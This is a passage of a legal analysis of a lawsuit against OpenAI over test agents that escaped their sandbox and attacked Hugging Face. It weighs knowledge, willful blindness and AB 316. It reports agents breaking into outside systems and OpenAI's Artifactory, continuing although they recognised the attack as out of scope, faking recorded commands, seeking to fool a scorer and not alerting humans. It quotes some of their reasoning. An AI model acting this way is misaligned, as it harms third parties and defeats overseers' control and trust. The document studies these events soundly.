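At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but thought an outside process had probably shut them down. The cause may have been a routine technical failure. If an employee stopped them on purpose, OpenAI would have to explain what that person had seen a week before the alert.

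### What the agents wrote

LASST cites the agents' reasoning as evidence that they understood what they were doing. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites the investigators for the claim that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The phrase comes from the investigators' own summary of how the agents that joined the attack behaved, and no agent in their report uses it.

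The excerpts the investigators published support the first half of the claim. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found such statements often, but they looked in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody knows how common the statements were among the 700.

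There is less evidence for "unethical", and it is more mixed. Some agents asked whether the attack was ethical, and one decided to stay out of it because it looked malicious. In another case, an agent found email credentials on a server that agents had already broken into. It considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and asked on the message board for permission. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (deceiving or pressuring a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. These agents could recognise and respect a limit, but few applied one to Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

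Bot Mutiny reports that LASST took the phrase "clearly infrastructure hacking" from an OpenAI blog post, where an agent used it to describe a plan. If so, the quotation is useful to LASST because OpenAI itself published it. But the agents also attacked OpenAI's own Artifactory, which is also infrastructure, so the phrase alone does not show that the agent was writing about Hugging Face.

The finding that agents did not try to notify humans rests on broader evidence, because the investigators' AI analysts searched all of the transcripts. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered raising an alarm, and none of those agents did so. One agent asked itself, "We can notify? No user." Others decided that reporting was not their job, or took their concerns to the message board instead. OpenAI had apparently given them no obvious way to reach a person, and the agents did not look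 for one.

This evidence is about the agents. No employee is known to have read any of their reasoning during the attack, and whether a court can attribute that reasoning to the company is a separate question. The evidence does help LASST argue that OpenAI could have found out what the agents were doing, since the reasoning was in records OpenAI was already keeping.

### RubyGems and the Australian government sites

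The attack on RubyGems and the intrusions into Australian government websites became known after July, but both appear to have begun before the restart. Constantin dates the RubyGems attack to May. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

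For the safeguards allegation, when OpenAI found out about the attack matters more than when it happened. An employee who knew in June that an agent had entered a government portal would have had a clear warning that agents could harm outsiders. If OpenAI found out in August or September, the incident is not evidence of what it knew on 7 July, though it still suggests a wider problem with containment.

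The public record does not show when OpenAI learned of the Medicare portal breach or the attack on the public RubyGems library. If the Australian government heard of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, the company must have known about it by September. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' activity in May and June in some detail but mentions neither incident. OpenAI may not have known about them on 26 August, or may have left them out because they were unrelated to Hugging Face. The report does describe agents using a malicious Ruby package to take over Artifactory on 13 July, but that was a separate attack on OpenAI's own system.

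### How a court would treat these sources

California's hearsay rule (Evidence Code section 1200) generally bars using a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true. Section 1220 makes an exception for a party's own statement when the other side offers it against that party, and section 1222 extends this to statements by people the party authorised to speak for it on the subject. OpenAI published its technical report and blog posts in its own name, so LASST should be able to use them.

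OpenAI cannot use the exception to offer its own report as proof that its leaders had failed to grasp the importance of the message board, and would probably need someone to testify to that. If LASST quotes part of the report, section 356 allows OpenAI to introduce the rest of what it wrote on the same subject. OpenAI can also explain or contradict its earlier statements, because an admission of this kind is evidence and does not permanently bind the company.

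OpenAI's description of its new precautions is harder for LASST to use. Section 1151 bars evidence of safety measures taken after an event if it is offered to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. LASST could try to offer the description for another purpose, such as showing that the injunction it wants would be practicable.

The investigators' report is not OpenAI's statement, even though OpenAI invited the investigators and could remove confidential details. LASST would probably have to call one of the investigators as a witness, or get the transcripts and have its own expert study them. Whether the agents' reasoning is hearsay is a newer question. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data produced by an automatic traffic camera were not hearsay, because the Evidence Code does not provide for statements by machines. A judge might treat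 an agent's reasoning the same way, although it looks much more like a statement than a photograph does.

LASST would also have to show that the transcripts are genuine. OpenAI could point out that agents faked some of the commands recorded in them. That objection would be weaker against the agents' recorded reasoning, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in altering it.

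### The records that are missing

LASST has no record of how OpenAI's staff made their decisions. The most valuable document would be the approval for the restart on 7 July, along with whatever the approver had read. The messages and incident tickets from 27 June would be the next most valuable, as they should show why on-call staff let the test continue and whether they told anyone more senior. LASST would also want to know which team saw forbidden internet access in May and where its report went, if it wrote one.

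Very little is public about the original decision on safeguards either. OpenAI has explained why it tests without classifiers, but has not published any assessment of what could happen to outsiders if the sandbox failed. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Minutes from that group could show whether OpenAI considered the danger and accepted it or nobody raised it, which would be more informative than another account of what the agents did.

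If the case gets far enough, LASST can demand such documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. OpenAI may be able to withhold part of its investigation. It says outside lawyers took part and experts including CrowdStrike were hired to assist them, and the law protects many communications with lawyers and the experts who assist them. Messages engineers wrote to each other in May, June and early July would be harder to protect, because the engineers were doing their ordinary work.

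A court could still exclude those messages as hearsay. California courts do not automatically treat an employee's remark as the company's own, and they look at whether the employee had authority to speak for the company. In some cases, LASST could avoid this problem by using a message only to show that its reader had received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct.

Hugging Face also has its own logs, which could confirm the intrusion independently of OpenAI. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so LASST would need its cooperation or a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

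The table sorts LASST's main allegations by who has established them so far.

| Source of the claim | Allegation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by OpenAI | The tests ran without production classifiers | Who approved this, and whether they considered the risk to outsiders |
| Stated by OpenAI | Agents reached the internet by 26 May | Whom the team that noticed it told |
| Stated by OpenAI | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June | Why on-call staff let the test continue the next day |
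| Stated by OpenAI | OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July | What the person who approved the restart knew |
| Stated by OpenAI | Agents used exposed credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face | Whether anyone at OpenAI noticed before 19 July |
| Found by outsiders | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | How accurately AI analysts identified the attackers |
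| Found by outsiders | Some agents knew that the attack was out of scope and unethical | How many did, since the search covered few transcripts |
| Found by outsiders | Agents did not try to notify humans | Whether they had any practical way to do so |
| Inferred by LASST | OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards | Whether knowledge of earlier misuse reached the people in charge |
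| Inferred by LASST | Employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face knowingly or through willful blindness | Almost everything about their state of mind |
| Inferred by LASST | The agents will probably break out again without a court order | Whether OpenAI's new controls work |

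## Intent, knowledge and willful blindness

OpenAI left its classifiers off on purpose, but that alone does not show that it broke California's anti-hacking law. A company can intend to switch off a safeguard without intending a break-in or knowing about one. Suppose a car maker disables a speed limiter to measure a car's top speed on a closed track, and the car goes through the barrier and hits a house. The company did not mean to hit the house, and it may have believed that the barrier would hold.

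LASST's claim under the CDAFA concerns the unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems. The missing safeguards support that claim only as far as they show what OpenAI's staff knew or believed about the barrier meant to contain the agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with its models. But it calls the attack itself "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about what OpenAI should have expected. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither accusation seems to require proof that an employee knew of the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas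 LASST's CDAFA claim seems to require that or something close to it.

### The three offences

LASST alleges three offences under Penal Code section 502(c). All three use the word "knowingly", but it applies to different acts. Under section 7 of the same code, a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act an offence, even if they do not know that it is illegal. OpenAI could therefore defend itself by showing that its staff did not know what the agents were doing, but not by saying that it had misunderstood the statute.

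The access offence suits LASST best. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's systems "[k]nowingly and without permission" or caused others to do so. The statute's definition of access includes giving a computer instructions, so a single command on a Hugging Face server would count. The offence also covers causing access, which matters because no OpenAI employee typed the commands. On the natural reading, a person who causes access must know that their conduct is leading to access to a computer.

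LASST probably does not have to show that anyone knew the computer was Hugging Face's. The statute refers to "any computer", so an employee who knew that agents were breaking into strangers' servers could hardly use not knowing whose servers they were as a defense. But knowing that agents were on the internet would not be enough. OpenAI had forbidden many of its agents to go online, and one of them could break that rule just by reading a public web page, which does not necessarily break anyone else's rules.

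Courts have also considered whether a defendant knew it lacked permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company knew from then on that it had no permission. LASST should have less trouble on this point, because nobody could have thought that Hugging Face permitted agents to enter with leaked credentials. Anyone at OpenAI who knew of the access would therefore have known that it was unauthorised.

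The data offence punishes someone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" data. "Knowingly" applies to the access, and "without permission" applies to the taking, copying or use. The Ninth Circuit read it that way in *United States v. Christensen* (2015), writing that the offence "merely requires knowing access". A California appeal court also treated knowing access as the mental element in *People v. Hawkins* (2002), a prosecution over source code belonging to the defendant's former employer, and did not require a further wrongful purpose.

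Under *Hawkins*, LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted Hugging Face's data, but it must still prove knowing access. The defendant in that case was accused of taking the code himself, and the data offence lacks the words "causes to be accessed". LASST therefore has to persuade a court that the agents' access was OpenAI's own access, or that the offence covers a company whose software took the data.

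The third offence is knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant", which the statute defines as a set of instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information in a computer without the owner's permission. The definition covers more than the viruses and worms given as examples, and the malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return confidential files could plausibly meet it.

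In this offence, "knowingly" applies to introducing the contaminant. An agent designed and uploaded the dataset, and no employee is known to have seen it before the attack ended. The offence also has no "causes" wording. LASST would find this offence harder to prove than the access offence if it had to rely on what people at OpenAI knew.

### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows the offence

LASST relies on the UCL because it cannot sue directly under section 502, which gives that right to the owner or lessee of the computer or data who suffers damage or loss. The UCL prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts and practices, and a plaintiff may rely on any one of the three grounds.

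Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff asks the court to treat a violation of another law as a violation of the UCL too. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court described this as borrowing. The other law can be a criminal statute, and the plaintiff does not need a prior conviction. As in most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the violation more likely than not occurred.

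A UCL claim based on an offence under another law requires every element of that offence, including the mental element. Lawyers often call the UCL a strict liability statute, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove a guilty state of mind. For the unlawful branch, this means only that the UCL adds no mental element of its own. In *Ingels v. Westwood One Broadcasting Services* (2005), a California appeal court held that a defendant cannot be liable for an unlawful practice without having violated another law. If OpenAI did not act "knowingly" under section 502, it did not violate that section, and LASST cannot base a claim under the unlawful branch on it.

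LASST's claim under the "unfair" branch would survive such a finding, because it does not depend on a violation of CDAFA, the anti-hacking law. LASST would then be arguing about how OpenAI treated the risk to other people.

### Actual knowledge

Lotz reports that LASST alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that the employees or officers behind the intrusion either had "actual knowledge" of it or were willfully blind to it. Some of the agents plainly understood that the attack was out of bounds. But if a court will not treat an agent's understanding as the company's, LASST needs the allegation about employees and officers.

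Courts can infer actual knowledge from circumstances, without a confession, but California courts apply a strict standard to that inference. In *RSB Vineyards v. Orsi* (2017), a dispute over defects in a building that the sellers had turned into a wine-tasting room, the appeal court distinguished what a defendant "must have known" from what the defendant "should have known". Only evidence that the defendant "must have known" supports a finding of actual knowledge.

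Events after the attack suggest that the people handling it did not know of OpenAI's role. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Nobody has produced evidence that this was staged, though someone who already knew could have staged it. A researcher may also have known when the security team did not.

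LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, has since become one of the lawyers on the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought in November against OpenAI and four other AI developers. It describes the hack as an incident "which OpenAI did not discover until days after it happened", a description that fits poorly with actual knowledge. The description does not bind LASST, which is not a plaintiff in that case, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote it.

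The sentence is compatible with willful blindness, since a person who avoids finding something out has not discovered it. It is also compatible with Law360's summary of LASST's suit, if OpenAI "knew" that its agents had misbehaved before July. That is a narrower claim than that OpenAI knew they were inside another company's servers.

### The test for willful blindness

The leading American definition of willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer outside the United States, where the product carried no American patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not say that the design was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent.

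The US Supreme Court held that willful blindness can stand in for knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The defendant must actually hold that belief, and it is not enough that a reasonable person would have held it. The Court found that the company in that case met both requirements. The company knew it had copied a successful product, and it could hardly have had any reason to keep this from its own lawyer other than to avoid learning the truth.

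The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's looser standard, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. The difference matters for LASST because a manager who knows that agents might escape and restarts the test anyway may be reckless without being willfully blind. Under the Supreme Court's standard, the manager must also believe that a break-in is probably happening and then act to avoid confirming it.

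*Global-Tech* interpreted a federal patent statute, so California courts do not have to follow it when interpreting the Penal Code. California has no settled rule applying the *Global-Tech* two-part test to section 502, and some California cases in related areas require actual knowledge. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an appeal court held that a bank was liable for helping with a fraud only if it actually knew of the specific wrong.

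OpenAI could argue from this that "knowingly" in section 502 requires actual knowledge. It could add that courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. LASST would answer that courts have long treated deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, because otherwise people could avoid liability by choosing not to learn the facts. A California judge would probably accept some version of this doctrine, and *Global-Tech* is the obvious source for its terms. LASST should not count on a broader version, since the Supreme Court chose those terms to keep willful blindness distinct from recklessness.

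### LASST's argument step by step

Press accounts report the parts of LASST's argument without setting it out in order. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI knew that it was testing skilled hacking agents without the usual safeguards.
2. OpenAI knew before 7 July that agents had got past its containment.
3. OpenAI resumed the tests although the conditions that had led to those escapes remained.
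4. OpenAI therefore believed that agents would probably access other people's computers without permission.
5. OpenAI's staff either knew when this happened or deliberately avoided finding out.
6. OpenAI therefore knowingly caused the access to Hugging Face.

OpenAI has conceded the facts behind the missing safeguards. It had also identified the danger before the hack and built network controls against it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that these controls were meant to address risks including "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity".

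The objection is that this knowledge concerns OpenAI's own test. A company that removes a filter to measure a model's skill has a reason that does not involve anyone else's computer, and it knows that the sandbox is still there. The missing filter makes an attack more dangerous if the agents get out, but has little bearing on whether they will.

OpenAI has also disclosed the earlier escapes. LASST's difficulty is that the internal team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each knew different things. OpenAI wrote that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when it resumed the tests.

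A court can treat a company as knowing some of what its employees know. Under Civil Code section 2332, a company is deemed to have notice of anything that its agents (here, people who act on its behalf) have notice of and ought to pass on to it. If the internal team should have reported what it saw in May, OpenAI may not be able to defend itself by saying its leaders were never told.

It is less clear whether a court may find that a company had a guilty state of mind by combining the knowledge of employees who were each innocent. A federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine employees' knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a prosecution over unreported cash withdrawals. Another rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money. Neither decision binds a California court.

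Even if a court added everything together, OpenAI would have known mainly about attacks on its own systems. Artifactory ran on those systems, so the June takeover was not an unauthorised entry into anyone else's. The agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and their entry into an Australian government portal in June were much more like the July hack. This step would be far stronger if LASST could show that somebody at OpenAI knew of either episode before 7 July.

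#### The repair

OpenAI's best objection is to the claim that it resumed the tests under the same conditions. It had rebuilt Artifactory and tightened the controls on it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Someone who believes a repair works may be wrong, or even careless, but is not willfully blind, because they do not believe that another escape is highly probable.

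LASST can question what OpenAI thought it had repaired. In its August post, OpenAI described two similar escapes. In May and again on 8 July, agents used different flaws to make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses for them. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents could still reach Artifactory, a complicated program with its own internet connection.

This is a good reason to think the repair was inadequate. It would show knowledge only if somebody at OpenAI had reached the same conclusion before approving the restart. An unreasonable belief can be sincere, but the more unreasonable it is, the more readily a court may doubt that anyone held it. LASST would want a message from an engineer warning that agents would get through the rebuilt service too, and a reply from the person who approved the restart.

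Axios reported that OpenAI cleared the message board, but OpenAI described this as a side effect of the rebuild. If someone wiped the board deliberately, that person knew the agents had been cooperating and had some reason to expect them to try again. Axios may only have been summarising the result of the rebuild, so the difference in wording proves little without internal records.

#### The probability of a break-in

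LASST must then show that OpenAI's staff not only feared another escape but also believed agents would break into strangers' computers. An agent that escapes might only read a bug report or download a paper. The staff would have had to think unauthorised access was highly probable, not merely possible.

OpenAI found that attempts to inspect network settings and search for hidden files had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Someone who had seen that trend in June would have had more reason to worry about what the prototype might do. But OpenAI says it found the trend in a retrospective analysis, so the finding is not evidence of what anyone believed when the tests resumed.

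Timing makes willful blindness even harder to prove, because it concerns a fact that already exists. When OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's servers in that test, so there was no break-in for anyone to avoid learning about. A person can know in advance that something will happen only if it is practically certain, and LASST has no evidence that a break-in at Hugging Face or anywhere else was.

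LASST would have a stronger argument if it focused on the following days, when there were signs of the intrusion that employees could have seen. On 9 July, an agent found an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and took control of the application's sandbox. It posted the words "MODAL_FUNCTION_RCE_DISCOVERED" on the message board ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine). An employee who read that message would have learned that the agents had gotten into someone else's system. Leaving the tests running after that would look much more like knowingly causing further access.

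#### The failure to look

OpenAI has not reported that anyone read the message. To prove willful blindness, LASST must show that someone avoided reading it, and the published evidence supports this part of its case least. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to this kind of test. If that was because the system was new or staff were busy, nobody acted deliberately to avoid the truth. If someone switched the monitoring off to get a cleaner measurement, they acted deliberately, but not to avoid the truth.

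The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. This wording covers both a failure to understand the signs and a decision to disregard them by someone who may have known what they meant. The state can plead both, but LASST's argument requires that somebody understood enough to look away.

The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June come closest to willful blindness. But they had investigated before deciding, and their mistake may have been one of judgement. The case for willful blindness would be stronger if they had cut the investigation short because they expected to find something that would force them to stop the test.

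OpenAI's response on 5 July also weighs against willful blindness, because a company that wanted to remain ignorant would not have investigated as it did. Different people may have handled the tests between 8 and 13 July, so someone at OpenAI could still have avoided learning the facts at another time, but LASST would have to say who did and which facts they avoided.

LASST does not yet have the evidence it would need to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access to Hugging Face. AB 316 would not help prove this, because it deals with the agents' autonomy rather than what OpenAI's staff knew.

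### Three companies that switch off the filter

Invented cases can help show how much depends on what a company knew. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Rowan, each test an agent's hacking skill in a sandbox. Each company switches off the filter that normally blocks attack code so that it can measure what the agent can do. On the third day, each agent gets out and breaks into a stranger's server.

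Alder has never seen an agent escape. Its staff know the agent can attack software, which is why they are testing it, and they know no sandbox is perfect. They do not know that the agent is in the stranger's server, and they have no reason to think it probably is. Alder switched off the filter intentionally but did not knowingly cause the agent's access to the server. If it never checked whether the sandbox was sound, it may have been negligent.

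Last week, Birch saw its agents escape by taking over the server from which they download software. Its engineers fixed the flaw and restarted the test, and the agents then found another flaw. If the engineers believed their fix had worked, Birch did not knowingly cause the break-in either.

Suppose one of Birch's engineers had written to the manager, "This will hold for a day at most," and the manager had agreed but restarted the test to meet a deadline. The manager would have expected an escape, but that does not amount to knowing that the agent would enter someone else's server. Nor would it be willful blindness, because the manager did not avoid learning anything. LASST could make a strong case that the manager was reckless, but it could prove knowledge only if the manager was practically certain that the agent would break in somewhere.

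Rowan makes the same repair as Birch and restarts. The next day, its head of security notices traffic suggesting that the agent is probably logging in to an outsider's server. He tells his staff not to open the network logs until the test is over, because "if we look, we'll have to stop". Rowan meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test because its head of security believes that a break-in is probably happening and has deliberately avoided confirming it. If a court accepts willful blindness under section 502 and treats his state of mind as the company's, Rowan has knowingly caused the access that follows.

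If Rowan's logs go unread only because the one employee who checks them is on holiday, that isn't willful blindness. The logs contain the same evidence, but nobody has chosen not to look at it.

On the published evidence, OpenAI most resembles Birch. It knew of earlier escapes, repaired what it had found and resumed. Several unknown facts could make it more like Rowan. The most interesting is the reason many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues could not explain. If a person stopped those agents after seeing what they were doing, LASST would have its first evidence that someone at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening. If the person only suspected an attack and chose not to check, that would be evidence of willful blindness.

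## Whether the agents' autonomy shields OpenAI

Even if nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, some of the agents did. LASST can therefore also argue that the agents' actions and understanding count as OpenAI's own, which would mean the company acted knowingly. In its complaint, which Constantin quotes, LASST states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST can rely on AB 316 for the actions, but for the understanding it has to rely on older law about companies and the people who work for them, which does not fit software well.

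### What AB 316 says

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, six months before the hack. In a lawsuit alleging that AI harmed the plaintiff, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI can hardly deny that it developed and used its own models. The section has no exception for models that a company uses only internally, so it covers the research prototype as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

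Maggy Krell, the state assemblywoman who wrote the bill, was thinking largely of children. In a press release from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. *AB 316* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), a summary for senators, covered a wider range of uses, including self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Its one example of a company trying the defence was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

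The office knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. AB 316 therefore barred an argument that courts were already likely to reject, which limits how much it adds to LASST's case.

### What OpenAI can still argue

The version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that Krell introduced in January 2025 contained the ban but didn't list what a defendant could still argue. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to address this, and the Assembly accepted the changes a week later by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

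Under the amended law, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It can also present evidence of comparative fault, meaning the share of the blame that belongs to "any other person or entity". OpenAI could point to the flaw in JFrog's software, the people who left Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. This might reduce what OpenAI had to pay in a suit for damages, but it matters less here because LASST is not asking for damages. OpenAI could not assign blame to the agents themselves unless a court treated them as an "entity", which would revive Air Canada's argument.

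OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the route the agents took. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, anticipates developers making this argument when the path from an agent to the harm is new or obscure, and contends that accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place. On that view, OpenAI would need to have foreseen the kind of harm, not each step. An article by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes it harder to argue that even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. Writing in *Fortune* a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Toner (2026) said that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that nobody knew how to prevent one. But an industry's general expectation that such an incident will happen one day does not amount to knowledge that one is happening.

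AB 316's wording on causation is harder to apply. It bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but lets it present evidence about what caused the harm. That evidence plainly includes the agents' decision to attack Hugging Face. A court could let OpenAI use the agents' records to show how the hack happened and what else contributed to it, but not to argue that the agents' independent choice relieves the company of responsibility. The law had been in force for only nine months when LASST sued, so judges have had little time to settle the question.

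### Why AB 316 does not supply knowledge

Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, but it does not bar OpenAI from arguing that it did not know what the AI was doing. LASST still has to prove each element of the offence, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

AB 316 stops a company from using an AI agent's autonomy to put itself in a better position than if ordinary software had done the same thing, but nothing in the law's text puts the company in a worse position. For example, if a bug in a company's backup program makes it log in to a stranger's server, the company can say that it did not know. If an AI agent logs in instead, the company can still say so, provided that is true.

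LASST could find some support for a broader reading in the floor analysis, which quotes Krell as saying that the bill would ensure that a legal entity answers "if AI is shown to violate the law". That might describe an agent that breaks into a server while recognising that it has no permission. But the statute does not contain those words, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the bill as preserving an existing principle and discusses it mainly in terms of negligence. The CDAFA offences also apply to a "person", which under the Penal Code includes a corporation but not, on any ordinary reading, software.

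Legislators can expressly remove a mental element, but AB 316 contains no such provision. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) mentions a federal bill from December 2023 that would have done this for violations of securities law involving AI. The bill would have made a company liable regardless of what it knew or intended, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

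### A plaintiff that the agents did not hack

AB 316 refers to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". Hugging Face could easily allege such a harm. Bot Mutiny reports that Whitmer told *WIRED* his group had gone ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. LASST says it was harmed because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects, including to give three briefings about the hack.

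OpenAI can argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST then chose to spend its time on the matter. LASST can answer that AB 316 requires only an allegation of harm and does not limit the kind of harm. To sue under the UCL, LASST must show that it lost money or property as a result of OpenAI's conduct. If a court accepted that LASST had suffered such a loss, it would probably also accept that LASST had alleged a harm under AB 316. Otherwise, it would probably end the case, and AB 316 would no longer matter.

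If LASST somehow kept its right to sue but lost the benefit of AB 316, its case would be only slightly weaker, because OpenAI could again use an argument that no defendant was known to have won with.

### Employees' knowledge and software's

Under a doctrine called respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if no manager knew of them. The doctrine can extend to crimes. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose employees had paid illegal rebates to a shipper. Section 2332 of the Civil Code, the rule on notice, can similarly attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. If OpenAI had employed a human hacker who broke into Hugging Face to finish an assignment, LASST would have had a reasonable argument that OpenAI itself had acted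 knowingly.

The Civil Code provides that "any person may be an agent", and software is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company that breaks into a building with a crowbar is responsible for the break-in, but the crowbar has no knowledge to attribute to the company. Unlike a crowbar, OpenAI's agents wrote down that the attack was unauthorised, and current law has no settled way to account for that difference.

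The reason for the rule about employees does not fit the agents well either. An employee's knowledge counts as the employer's because the employee has a duty to pass it on. The agents had no legal duty to report anything, and apparently no obvious way to do so. LASST could argue that a company that builds agents able to recognise a break-in, but gives them no way to report one, should not be better off than a company whose employees stay silent. That is a fair criticism of the design, but it comes closer to alleging carelessness than to proving knowledge.

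Courts do not always attribute even a human employee's knowledge to the employer. They generally make an exception when the employee was acting against the employer for private ends, because such an employee is unlikely to confess. OpenAI could invoke this exception by noting that its agents took over the company's own Artifactory server and looked for ways to fool its scorer. But the exception would probably not help OpenAI much, since the agents did these things in pursuit of a task OpenAI had given them.

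In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeal court wrote that vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, does not apply under the UCL. Another relied on that rule in *Emery v. Visa International Service Association* (2002) when it refused to hold Visa liable for lottery promotions sent by merchants. But in *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), an appeal court held a tax-preparation company responsible for misleading advertisements by franchisees, whom the court treated as the company's agents. The *Toomey* rule still gives LASST a reason to present the software as OpenAI's own tool rather than as a separate wrongdoer.

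Treating the agents as tools creates a difficulty for LASST, because a tool has no knowledge that a court could attribute to OpenAI. LASST would like the court to treat the agents as tools when deciding who broke in, but as employees when deciding what OpenAI knew, while OpenAI would prefer the reverse.

### Agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the premise that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving a job to software instead of an employee. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would judge whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the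 program had behaved reasonably.

They justify this on the ground that the law requires proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to prove the speaker's state of mind, partly so that fear of a mistaken prosecution would not silence lawful speech. Software has no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its users the benefit of the higher standard.

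Under this approach, LASST would need to show that OpenAI had tested its models unreasonably. It would not need an engineer's message admitting that agents were inside Hugging Face, or any of the agents' reasoning. But Ayres and Balkin are proposing how the law should develop, and their examples are defamation and copyright, not hacking. A judge applying the CDAFA could not simply replace its requirement that a defendant act "knowingly" with a test of reasonableness.

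Their argument from freedom also has a weakness, because the liability would fall on people and companies. If a developer could be found to have hacked illegally whenever a sandbox fails, it might run fewer tests, including useful ones. That worry matters less in LASST's suit than it would in a prosecution, since LASST wants an injunction and nobody would go to prison.

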